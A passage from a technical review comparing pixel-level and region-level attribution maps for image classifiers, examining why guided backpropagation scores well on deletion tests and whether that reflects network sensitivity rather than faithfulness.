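| Random Direction IG | pixel | 0.082 | 0.149 |
| SmoothGrad | pixel | 0.083 | 0.564 |
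| Vanilla gradient | pixel | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| Grad-CAM | cell of a 7 × 7 grid, smoothed | 0.165 | 0.630 |

Guided IG is a variant of integrated gradients that chooses its path according to the size of the gradients. It is unrelated to guided backpropagation. Blur IG starts its path from a blurred copy of the image instead of a blank one, and IG-IDGI discards part of each gradient along the path as noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 25 noisy copies of the image. Random Direction IG follows random paths, and Kowsar and colleagues included it as a lower bound for the others.

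Guided backpropagation comes fourth, but its mean score differs from that of integrated gradients by only 0.001, which is too little to mean anything. Scores vary a lot between images, with a spread of 0.06 around guided backpropagation's mean and 0.14 around Grad-CAM's. If these spreads are standard deviations, the 0.109 gap between the two means is still far too large to be sampling error with thousands of images.

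The extra blocking at the ReLUs accounts for just over a quarter of guided backpropagation's lead over Grad-CAM in deletion score. The vanilla gradient, which has the same resolution without that blocking, already scores 0.079 lower than Grad-CAM, and the blocking lowers the score by another 0.030. Yet the vanilla gradient has the second-worst insertion score in the table. Random Direction IG is a more extreme case, with the worst insertion score but a deletion score half of Grad-CAM's.

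Resolution alone does not determine how the methods rank. Occlusion gives one score to each 10 by 10 square, about 500 per image, and it beats the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad as well as Grad-CAM. It may have a built-in advantage because it scores squares in a way that is close to what the deletion test measures.

The split between fine and coarse maps also appears in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, where Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) ran eight methods on ImageNet images with ResNet-50. They did not test guided backpropagation, but several of their scores are close to those of Kowsar and colleagues. The deletion score was 0.059 for integrated gradients, 0.088 for occlusion and 0.169 for Grad-CAM. RISE, another region-level method, scored 0.134.

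### Insertion gives a different order

Grad-CAM has the worst deletion score in the table but the best insertion score, at 0.630. Guided backpropagation ranks fifth on insertion, at 0.368. Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.15, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite orders. In the original comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues, the two tests ranked the methods identically, but all of those methods were region-level.

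Kowsar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM restores confidence quickly because its scores concentrate on the object, while sparse or noisy maps restore it slowly. They attribute Grad-CAM's weaker deletion score to irrelevant material in its coarse regions. The shape of the regions could produce the same pattern, since an insertion test on a Grad-CAM map uncovers a connected piece of the object early.

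A method can score well on both deletion and insertion. In the results of Vandersmissen and Oramas, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.071 on deletion and 0.603 on insertion, close to the best on both. Integrated gradients scored slightly better on deletion, at 0.059, but only 0.500 on insertion.

Changing how the network is trained, rather than the attribution method, can also improve the insertion score without improving the deletion score. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) reports results for seven attribution methods on classifiers trained in a new way. On a dataset of pet photographs, the training improved the insertion score for all seven methods and the deletion score for none. On ImageNet, it improved the deletion score for all the methods except guided backpropagation, whose score rose from 7.60 to 8.03, apparently in per cent.

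Kowsar and colleagues settle such disagreements by averaging each method's rank over all the measures, but their averages are hard to use because the main paper and the supplement conflict. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the main paper puts Grad-CAM ahead, with an average rank of 2.67 against 4.50 for guided backpropagation, while the supplement puts guided backpropagation ahead, with 3.83 against 4.50. The supplement's averages do follow from its own columns. Grad-CAM, for example, ranks 1st, 11th, 1st, 1st, 3rd and 10th on the six measures, which averages to 4.50.

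Even the consistent version counts one set of numbers twice in its average. Two of the six measures, PIC and AIC, restore a blurred image step by step. PIC tracks the model's confidence and AIC tracks whether the model classifies the image correctly, but their columns match to three decimals for every method, which looks like an error. Grad-CAM, which ranks first on the average, benefits most from the double counting. The separate deletion and insertion scores are safer to use.

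### On two transformers the method becomes the vanilla gradient

The ImageNet tests also covered ViT-Base, a vision transformer, and the image encoder of CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. Kowsar and colleagues report these deletion and insertion scores:

| Method | ViT-Base, deletion | ViT-Base, insertion | CLIP, deletion | CLIP, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.163 | 0.257 | 0.093 | 0.173 |
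| Vanilla gradient | 0.163 | 0.257 | 0.093 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.138 | 0.525 | 0.248 | 0.384 |
| Guided IG | 0.068 | 0.390 | 0.065 | 0.307 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.145 | 0.289 |

The first two rows match, probably because neither model has ReLUs. The remaining differences between the two methods are tiny and occur in the measures that add random noise to the image, where two runs on identical maps could easily differ in the third decimal.

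The medical results give some further support. The two methods' scores also match on CLIP for medical sets such as BloodMNIST and PathMNIST. They usually differ on the model listed as ViT-Base, but for the medical sets Kowsar and colleagues loaded weights for MedViT, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The guided backpropagation rule would apply to any ReLUs in the convolutional layers.

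The transformer scores are therefore evidence only about the vanilla gradient. It scores worse than Grad-CAM on the deletion test with ViT-Base, but much better with CLIP, so the advantage of pixel-level maps over Grad-CAM depends on the model as well as the resolution.

### On medical images the order sometimes reverses

The ten medical sets come from MedMNIST, a collection of small images for benchmarking classifiers. Kowsar and colleagues used a separately trained ResNet-50 for each set. The table starts with the sets on which Grad-CAM had the lower deletion score.

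| Dataset | Type of image | Guided backpropagation, deletion | Grad-CAM, deletion | Guided backpropagation, insertion | Grad-CAM, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | ultrasound | 0.917 | 0.411 | 0.802 | 0.474 |
| OrganAMNIST | CT | 0.308 | 0.216 | 0.410 | 0.316 |
| PathMNIST | tissue slides | 0.370 | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.326 |
| TissueMNIST | microscopy | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
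| RetinaMNIST | eye photographs | 0.271 | 0.274 | 0.541 | 0.452 |
| OrganSMNIST | CT | 0.306 | 0.317 | 0.268 | 0.315 |
| BloodMNIST | microscopy | 0.070 | 0.094 | 0.115 | 0.099 |
| OrganCMNIST | CT | 0.422 | 0.555 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| OCTMNIST | retinal scans | 0.169 | 0.374 | 0.435 | 0.511 |
| DermaMNIST | skin | 0.119 | 0.351 | 0.318 | 0.222 |

Guided backpropagation does better on six datasets and Grad-CAM on four, though RetinaMNIST and OrganSMNIST are close to ties. On TissueMNIST and RetinaMNIST, the network assigned nearly every test image to one class, so those two results deserve little weight. Without them, guided backpropagation leads five to three.

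BreastMNIST has the largest reversal. A deletion score of 0.917 means the network's confidence averaged above 0.9 over the whole run, even as the supposedly most important pixels were removed. The vanilla gradient (0.915) and occlusion (0.913) failed in the same way. BreastMNIST has only two classes, and the network will favour one of them even on a blank image. If it favours the class under test, its confidence in that class may hardly fall. This could explain why so many methods scored near 0.9, but not why Grad-CAM got a better score of 0.411. The test set is also small, at 156 images before the researchers removed the misclassified ones.

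The insertion scores on BreastMNIST also reverse the ImageNet pattern, with 0.802 for guided backpropagation and 0.474 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM therefore does not always score well on insertion and badly on deletion.

Kowsar and colleagues point out that signs of disease are often diffuse and faint, unlike the compact objects in ImageNet photographs. Another possible factor is that they enlarged the smaller images to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image carry almost the same information, so ranking pixels individually captures little real detail. Kowsar and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

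The comparison also depends on the network. On RetinaMNIST, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM had nearly the same deletion score with ResNet-50, but with the MedViT weights guided backpropagation scored 0.584 and Grad-CAM 0.144.

### The first one per cent of pixels

A deletion score covers the whole run, so it doesn't show how a method does on its highest-ranked pixels alone. Ying, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations*, stopped deleting at 1% of the image, about 500 pixels at the usual size, because they worried that larger deletions would change the image too much. They used two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, with 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They measured the average drop in class probability, so here a higher score is better.

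Guided backpropagation led Grad-CAM, two of its relatives and Full-Grad, another gradient method, over most of the range. It also beat the positive-evidence maps that Ying and colleagues were proposing. The average drops for guided backpropagation were:

| Pixels removed | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, AlexNet | Cats and dogs, VGG-16 | Cats and dogs, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
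| 0.5% | 0.317 | 0.286 | 0.062 | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0.541 | 0.496 | 0.101 | 0.127 |

On ImageNet, then, 1% of the pixels was enough to remove about half of the probability. The effect was much smaller with two classes.

Ying and colleagues then removed up to 10% of the pixels, starting with the lowest-ranked, which should cause little change if the map is good. Guided backpropagation did extremely badly, with drops so large that some of its curves went beyond the range of the charts. The researchers suggest that its scores may indicate what the network is sensitive to rather than what it relied on.

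The ranking rule is another possible cause. Guided maps contain negative scores, often next to the positive ones along an edge. If the bottom of the ranking consisted of the most negative scores, the test would have removed pixels from the same edges as before. Ying and colleagues define the least important pixels in their own maps as those with scores near zero, but they give no such rule for guided backpropagation. The bad result is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it first appears.

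Another experiment in the same paper raises doubt about the test. Ying and colleagues added their maps of positive and negative evidence together. A pixel with a negative total should count against the class, so removing such pixels should raise the class's probability. Removing 1% of the image this way raised the probability by 0.010 on AlexNet but lowered it by 0.083 on VGG-16. Removing the pixels with the most positive totals lowered VGG-16's probability by slightly less, 0.074. Either the map had the signs wrong for VGG-16, or removing a few hundred separate pixels lowers the network's confidence whether they count for or against the class.

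### A much smaller gap on COCO and VOC

In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) found hardly any difference between guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. They introduced HiPe, a method that masks large areas first and then subdivides only those that matter, and compared it with eight others on ResNet-50. They used 1,000 random images from COCO and VOC, datasets of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. For deletion, they removed 1% of the pixels per step by setting them to zero, which is the mean colour after the usual standardisation. For insertion, they started from a blurred image.

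| Method | COCO, deletion | COCO, insertion | VOC, deletion | VOC, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Deconvnet | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| RISE | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| HiPe | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

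Guided backpropagation beats Grad-CAM on deletion by 0.02 on COCO and 0.01 on VOC, and trails it by about as much on insertion. Excitation backpropagation, which passes the class score back through positive weights only, has the lowest deletion scores. The vanilla gradient does worse than Grad-CAM on both datasets, the opposite of its result with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In these results, guided backpropagation's lead on deletion comes from its extra blocking rather than its resolution.

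All these deletion scores are several times higher than the ImageNet ones. The class probability must have stayed well above zero for much of the run, which may have reduced the differences between methods. ResNet-50 does not always produce a threefold gap between Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

### How weakly the measures agree

Gevaert and colleagues tested whether different measures of attribution quality agree with each other. They ran 14 attribution methods, including guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. The datasets ranged from 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits to ImageNet, and the networks ranged from a small convolutional network to ResNet-18.

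Changing the replacement value in the deletion test made only a moderate difference. On ImageNet, scores using the mean colour had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those using blurring and 0.85 with those using random noise. The insertion test was less stable, with a correlation of 0.54 between the mean colour and noise. Part of the agreement may come from the images rather than the maps, because Gevaert and colleagues average raw logits, and an image that starts with a high logit will tend to score high under any replacement.

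Correlations between different measures were mostly low, and Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the measures probably capture different properties of a map. On the three datasets with large images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME that scores whole segments, did well on some measures, while three fine-grained methods related to integrated gradients did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues think the difference in granularity could be the cause. In a closer comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP, one of the fine-grained methods, on most of the selected measures. But it did clearly worse on a test that counts how many pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes, and on one that removes whole segments.

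Gevaert and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether each measure ranks the methods consistently across images. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Most measures had low values, and insertion was among the lowest on nearly every dataset. A method with a better average score can therefore still lose on many images, and they recommend reporting the fraction of images on which one method beats another.

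## Why removing scattered pixels lowers confidence so fast

Ying and colleagues halved VGG-16's confidence by deleting only about 500 pixels, 1% of an ImageNet photograph, using a guided backpropagation ranking. A solid square of 500 pixels would be about a tenth as wide as the picture. Several mechanisms could explain why scattered removal lowers confidence so much, and most of them would operate even if the deleted pixels held no evidence for the class.

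### Scattered pixels reach more of the first layer

ResNet-50's first layer uses 7 by 7 filters that move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). On a 224 by 224 image, each filter is applied at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. A solid block of 22 by 22 pixels, about 1% of the image, overlaps 14 filter positions along each axis, so it affects 14 × 14 = 196 positions, or 1.6% of the total.

Suppose the same share is scattered at random instead. A filter position covers 49 pixels and stays intact only if all 49 survive, which has a probability of $0.99^{49} \approx 0.61$. The other 39%, about 4,900 positions, lose at least one pixel. The gap stays wide as the removal goes on:

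| Share of pixels removed | Positions touched by a solid block | Positions touched by random scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 196 (1.6%) | about 4,900 (39%) |
| 5% | 784 (6%) | about 11,500 (92%) |
| 10% | 1,444 (12%) | about 12,500 (99%) |

These numbers count the filter positions that lose at least one pixel, but they don't measure how much the losses matter. Every pixel lies under about 12 filter positions, so both patterns remove the same total amount of filter input. A position touched by the solid block loses 30 of its 49 pixels on average, and 64 positions lose all of them. With random scatter, a touched position typically loses one pixel. Whether 4,900 small losses do more damage than 196 large ones depends on how the filters react to a single pixel that differs from its neighbors.

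Guided backpropagation falls between the two patterns because its highest scores cluster along edges. If the top 1% of pixels formed three straight lines, each one pixel wide and about 160 pixels long, they would touch roughly 870 positions. Real guided maps are more broken up, so they should touch more positions.

### False edges and fine noise

Many filters in a network's early layers respond to contrast between neighbouring pixels, and an isolated grey or black pixel creates such contrast where there was none. For example, a filter that subtracts the average of the eight surrounding pixels from the middle one outputs zero on a clear sky with a uniform brightness of 0.8. If one pixel changes to a grey of 0.45, the output there drops to −0.35, and the outputs at its eight neighbours rise by about 0.04. A large grey block changes this filter's output only along the block's border, because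 the output inside is still zero.

A 22 by 22 block of removed pixels has 88 pixel sides bordering the rest of the image, while 484 isolated pixels have 1,936. An isolated pixel also spreads its energy evenly over all spatial frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the added noise is strongest, relative to the image, at the high frequencies that carry fine detail.

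*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) argues that replacing pixels in any deletion test creates a sharp contrast that the network never learned to process, so part of the drop in confidence is an error introduced by the test.

What replaces the removed pixels matters even for solid patches. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) covered one 14 by 14 patch at a time in 244 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. They counted the background patches that changed ResNet-50's class logit more than the median object patch did. The share was 22.4% with constant grey as the replacement and 16.2% with the patch's own average colour, which makes a softer border. Some background patches are real evidence, and grey also removes more colour information than the average does. But the photographs and patches were the same, so the extra six percentage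 points come from the replacement.

### A gradient ranking finds the sensitive pixels

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier give a different answer. The usual way to find one is to follow the gradient, which is also what vanilla gradient maps show. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) explain this connection in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. Most modern networks with ReLUs are piecewise linear, meaning they are linear within each small region of image space. If an image and its nearest adversarial version lie in the same region, the difference between them points in the direction of the gradient.

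Elliott and colleagues discuss two explanations for why such small changes can have large effects. Tiny changes to very many pixels can add up, even in a linear classifier. A deep network also multiplies the effects of its layers, so its response to some changes can grow exponentially with depth. Neither explanation requires the sensitive pixels to be on the object.

Deletion differs from an adversarial attack in one important way. To a first approximation, deleting a set $D$ of pixels changes the class score by

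$$\Delta f \approx \sum_{i \in D} g_i\,(r_i - x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the old value of pixel $i$, $r_i$ its replacement value and $g_i$ the derivative of the class score. An attacker picks each change so that every term in the sum is negative. In a deletion test, the replacement value fixes the sign, and turning a sensitive pixel grey may push the score up or down. As an invented example, suppose that 500 pixels can each move the logit by 0.02. An attacker who gets all the signs right lowers it by 10. With random signs, the total would typically be about 0.45 in either direction.

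Deleting pixels in order of gradient therefore resembles an adversarial attack that picks sensitive pixels but changes them in arbitrary directions. Confidence still falls quickly for two reasons. Deletion often changes a pixel by far more than an attacker would, so the linear approximation soon fails. A class probability of 0.95 can also fall much further than it can rise, so large changes in arbitrary directions will mostly lower it. Guided backpropagation may pick pixels whose deletion is slightly more likely to lower confidence than those picked by vanilla gradient, because its extra blocking favours pixels that feed units supporting the class.

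### Striding makes some pixels count more

ResNet-50's 7 by 7 filters have a stride of 2, so pixels alternate between falling under three and four filter positions along each axis. In every square of four neighbouring pixels, one falls under 9 positions, two under 12 and one under 16. In a gradient map, the pixel under 16 positions sums more signals than its neighbours, so it tends to score higher. A pixel-level ranking can select that pixel without the other three, whereas a region-level ranking has to select all four.

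Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) studied the resulting checkerboard pattern in maps computed at hidden layers. One of their methods leaves the network unchanged but, in the backward pass, averages four shifted copies of the gradient at each strided convolution after the first. This made the maps smoother. Averaged over three ImageNet networks and many layers, the deletion score worsened, rising by 16.2%, while the insertion score improved by 0.84%. Another method replaced the strided convolutions with trained substitutes that use pixels more evenly, and the deletion score rose by 11.8%. The researchers suggest that the original network may rely on fewer pixels because striding makes some count more than others.

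That is a conjecture, and the experiments only partly test it, because they concern hidden-layer maps and the researchers did not change the first strided layer. Any smoothing may also worsen a map's deletion score, whether or not striding caused the roughness.

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, searched directly for the fewest pixels whose removal changes the prediction. On ResNet-50, these pixels formed a similar grid, which continued faintly outside the object. The paper cites earlier work that attributes such grids to the network's skip connections, so striding isn't the only possible cause.

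Striding is probably a minor cause, because VGG-16 has no strided convolutions and loses confidence just as fast. Wagner and colleagues' masks had a deletion score of 0.064 on both networks.

### A random map beats most region-level methods on VGG-16

A control map that contains no information about the network shows how much of a low deletion score comes from the pattern of removed pixels alone. Danese and colleagues included two such controls in a comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. One control assigns random scores. The other assigns the highest scores to the centre of the image and smoothly lower scores towards the edges, so deletion removes a growing disc.

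The random map almost certainly scores every pixel independently. In a separate test on photographs of factory defects, the researchers measured how well each map separates the defect from its surroundings, with 0.5 being the score expected by chance. The random map scored 0.500 with a margin of 0.001. If it had assigned random scores to large cells instead of single pixels, its result would have been much further from 0.5.

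These are the results for the controls and some of the other methods. WaFR, the method Danese and colleagues propose, scores a 16 by 16 grid of patches at this image size. Grad-CAM++ is closely related to Grad-CAM.

| Map | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | VGG-16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 |
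| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.107 | 0.615 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.115 | 0.675 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.111 | 0.635 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.156 | 0.672 | 0.113 | 0.582 |
| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.640 |

On VGG-16, the random map had a better (lower) deletion score than 11 of the 13 perturbation-based methods, including RISE, LIME and occlusion. On ResNet-50, it scored better than four of the 13. Margins of error reach 0.02 for some methods, so several of the closest comparisons could be reversed. Even a tie would be a problem, though, because the random map contains no information about where the object is or what the network does.

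A network would score 0.090 if its confidence started at 0.9 and fell in a straight line to zero once 20% of the pixels had been removed. A person can usually recognise the subject of a photograph without trouble when a random fifth of its pixels are greyed out.

Objects in ImageNet tend to be near the middle of the image, so the centre map carries some information about where they are. In another test, its highest point landed on the object 69% of the time. Its insertion scores are far better than the random map's, but its deletion scores are worse on both networks. In this comparison, the pattern of removal affected deletion scores more than the map's accuracy in locating the object.

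Danese and colleagues also report a measure called µFidelity, in which the tester removes random sets of patches and checks whether the map's scores for them match the resulting changes in the output. The map being tested does not affect the shape of the removed areas. On this measure, the random map scored slightly below zero on both networks, as it should.

A region-level map can also get a very low deletion score if it ranks its regions well. WaFR scored 0.069 and 0.049 with a map made mostly of 14 by 14 patches, although the sharp edges of these patches may create artefacts of their own.

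The ResNet-50 comparison by Kowsar and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation scored 0.056 and Grad-CAM 0.165, has no random control. If the random score of 0.152 roughly applies here, deleting randomly scattered pixels would score about the same as Grad-CAM. The rest of guided backpropagation's lead would then come from which pixels it picks. That could be because those pixels held the evidence, or because the network is unusually sensitive to them.

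### Transformers hold up longer than convolutional networks

The centre map removes the same pixels in the same order whatever the network, which makes it useful for comparing architectures. Danese and colleagues ran it on two vision transformers as well, with these deletion scores:

| Network | Type | Deletion score of the centre map |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 0.169 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 0.194 |
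| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 0.327 |
| DeiT-B/16 | transformer | 0.335 |

With the same images and the same pixels removed, confidence fell much more slowly in the transformers. Part of the difference may come from how confident each network was on the intact images, which the deletion score does not correct for.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, the predictions of a convolutional network drifted towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", even with much of the object still in view. With a vision transformer, the researchers could drop the missing patches from the input instead of blacking them out, and the model was far more likely to keep a sensible prediction.

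If the mask itself starts to look like something else, such as a crossword puzzle, the probability of "goldfish" falls, but this drop in the deletion curve doesn't show that the network lost its evidence for a goldfish.

Omitting patches from a vision transformer's input would not help with a pixel-level map. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into 196 patches of 256 pixels each, and removing a random 1% of pixels damages about 92% of the patches. Omitting every damaged patch would leave almost nothing of the image, so the tester has to fill in the removed pixels with some replacement value, which omitting patches would otherwise avoid.

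These numbers also suggest that exposure alone doesn't explain the damage. Random scatter touches a larger share of patches in ViT-B/16 than of filter positions in ResNet-50, but Kowsar and colleagues found that vanilla gradient's deletion score was nearly twice as high on ViT-Base as on ResNet-50. How a network processes a damaged image seems to matter at least as much as how many of its patches or filter positions are damaged.

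### Adversarial perturbations as attribution maps

Elliott and colleagues turned adversarial perturbations into attribution maps, which makes it possible to see how such maps score. They looked for a changed image $x'$ that the network no longer assigns to the original class, while keeping three quantities small:

$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \big\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|^2.$$

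$M$ is the margin of the original class over the highest-scoring other class, and $T$ is a negative target, so reaching it changes the predicted class. The middle term, a perceptual loss, keeps the activations $C^{(l)}$ of chosen hidden layers close to their original values, so the perturbation can't rely on runaway growth through the layers. Without this term, the formula gives an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The last term keeps the changes to the pixels small. Each pixel's score is the size of its change, and an optional Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ smooths the map.

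They tested the maps on 5,000 ImageNet images with VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, and used mid-grey as the replacement value for deletion:

| Map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation with perceptual loss, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| The same, blur $\sigma = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| The same, blur $\sigma = 2.5$ | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| The same, blur $\sigma = 5$ | 0.12 | 0.63 |
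| Ordinary perturbation, no blur | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary perturbation, blur $\sigma = 2.5$ | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Difference between the image and a blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The unblurred map with the perceptual loss had the best deletion score of all the methods in the study. Elliott and colleagues' method had some advantage because they had used 500 images to choose layers for the middle term that gave a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

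The ordinary perturbation had the worst insertion score in the study, so restoring its top pixels did little to help the network recognise the object. It still did slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion. A ranking can evidently do well on the deletion test because its top pixels are where the network is easily disrupted.

Each increase in blur made the map's deletion score worse and its insertion score better. At $\sigma = 5$, the scores were almost the same as Grad-CAM's. The underlying perturbation had not changed, so making the map coarser was enough here to move its scores from those typical of a pixel-level method to those typical of a region-level one. Blurring also destroys any real detail, which could explain the worse deletion score, but the better insertion score is harder to explain that way.

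Guided backpropagation did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion here, whereas it did better on ResNet-50 in the study by Kowsar and colleagues. It did no better than the difference between the image and a blurred copy, which marks edges and texture without using a network. Vanilla gradient did worse still. A fine-grained map linked to the gradient therefore does not guarantee a low deletion score. The vanilla gradient's score of 0.19 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.090 that Danese and colleagues report for random scatter on VGG-16, although the networks and test settings differ.

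### A guard against false evidence

Wagner and colleagues knew that a search over individual pixels can turn into an adversarial attack, and they built in a defence. Their method finds a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and colour channel. The network sees $m \cdot x$, where a value of 0 turns the pixel into the average colour of the training data. To explain by deletion, they look for the mask that changes the output as much as possible while leaving most of the image alone. The search works by gradients, and the defence blocks the gradient at any hidden unit whose activation under the mask lies outside the range that the original image allows. For a ReLU with activation $h$, the gradient passes only if

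$$0 \le h(m \cdot x) \le h(x).$$

The rule discourages masks that activate units that were inactive for the original image, or that raise a unit's activation above its original level. It resembles the forward condition in guided backpropagation.

To test the defence, Wagner and colleagues started from a blank grey image and had the search restore parts of a photograph until the network predicted a class that wasn't in it. They targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. The mask could only fade the photograph's colours towards grey, separately for each pixel and colour channel. Without the defence, the search succeeded on all 1,000 images for each of four convolutional networks. One photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, was classified as a limousine with probability 1. With the defence, the search succeeded on two images for VGG-16 and none for the other three networks.

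This strongly suggests that a fine mask can create evidence as well as remove it. Earlier methods used low resolution or smoothing to protect against this, because a coarse mask has far fewer values to adjust.

With the defence on, the masks had much lower deletion scores than all the region-level methods in the original comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues, where the best score on ResNet-50 was 0.108. Wagner and colleagues attribute the improvement to fine detail that coarse methods cannot show, and note that most of the pixels their method highlights form edges of the object.

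The defence makes that reading more plausible, but it leaves two gaps. First, the test with absent classes shows that the defence stops a mask from creating evidence, but a deletion test only has to suppress evidence for the class that is present, and the rule lets a mask lower activations by any amount. Second, the defence applies only during the search for the mask. When the tester later greys out the top-ranked pixels in batches, those pixels can still create false edges.

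### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training uses perturbed images to teach a network not to react to small, well-aimed changes. If pixel-level maps outperform region-level maps on deletion tests because networks are sensitive to such changes, their lead should shrink in an adversarially trained network.

Herdt and colleagues tested one adversarially robust ResNet-50 alongside a standard one, on 500 ImageNet images. They did not include guided backpropagation, but they report scores for integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients, these are the best scores over several layers and variants:

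| Network | Integrated gradients, deletion | Grad-CAM, deletion | Integrated gradients, insertion | Grad-CAM, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.052 | 0.147 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.544 | 0.397 |

Grad-CAM's deletion score is 2.8 times that of integrated gradients in the standard network and 1.6 times in the robust one. The robust network is less accurate (58% against 76%) and probably less confident, which would lower all the deletion scores. That would shrink the absolute gap between the methods but not obviously the ratio, so the smaller ratio fits the idea that sensitivity explains part of integrated gradients' lead.

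The insertion scores changed too. The two methods tied in the standard network, but integrated gradients was clearly ahead in the robust one. Its best scores there came from maps at the level of the input pixels rather than hidden layers. The finer map therefore did better on both tests in the robust network, as one would expect if its pixels had more to do with the content of the image. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison used a single robust network and did not include guided backpropagation.

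Nielsen and colleagues studied robust networks with guided backpropagation and five other attribution methods, but none of their networks was adversarially trained. They used a Bayesian network, which has probability distributions instead of fixed weights, and a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images. They conclude that robust networks in general may not be easier to explain, even though their attribution maps look more convincing to people.

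Nielsen and colleagues reached that conclusion with their own measure, because they found that deletion and insertion contradict each other. Instead of removing pixels, they add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image and see how far accuracy falls. This avoids sharp edges, but it depends even more on sensitivity. Adding the vanilla gradient to the image is close to a basic adversarial attack. Vanilla gradient did best on this measure, as they had expected, and it would probably do so even if it were a poor guide to what the network had used.

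### Is sensitivity a fact about the model?

A defender of guided backpropagation can accept all of this and still reply that the network's output depends on these pixels, since greying them out destroys the prediction. On this view, if it seems strange that a few hundred specks matter so much, that is because the network is strange, and an accurate explanation should show it. Elliott and colleagues make the related point that adversarial perturbations and counterfactual explanations are both defined as the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome.

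This reply is right for some purposes. An engineer worried about dust on a lens or dead pixels in a camera wants to know where specks do the most harm. A pixel-level map with a low deletion score may be a good guide to this, and a smooth map that did not show the weakness would be misleading.

A map is usually called faithful if it shows what the network used to classify the intact photograph. Suppose that a patch of sky contributed nothing to the "goldfish" score, but replacing one of its pixels with a grey dot activates units that support "kite". This lowers the probability of "goldfish", so a map that ranks the pixel highly gets a better deletion score. The high rank correctly indicates that a grey dot there would change the output, but most people would take it to mean that the network recognised the goldfish by that pixel, which is false.

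The random control is a further problem for the defender, because removing randomly chosen pixels also lowers confidence fast on VGG-16. A second random selection would do the same, even though it would contain mostly different pixels. The fast drop therefore shows that the network depends on having nearly all of its pixels in place, rather than on the particular pixels removed. The defender's reply is strongest for the amount by which a score falls below the random control's. To find out whether that difference reflects content or only sensitivity, a tester has to change the test, for example by retraining the network on masked images or by filling each gap from its surroundings.

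## Whether the map depends on what the model decided

A deletion test changes the image and keeps the class fixed. Researchers have also kept the image fixed and changed the class to be explained, the network's weights or its training labels. If a guided map shows why a network classified an image as "goldfish", it should look different when the user asks for an explanation of "kite", or when someone scrambles the layers that distinguish goldfish from kites.

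### Nearly the same map for any class

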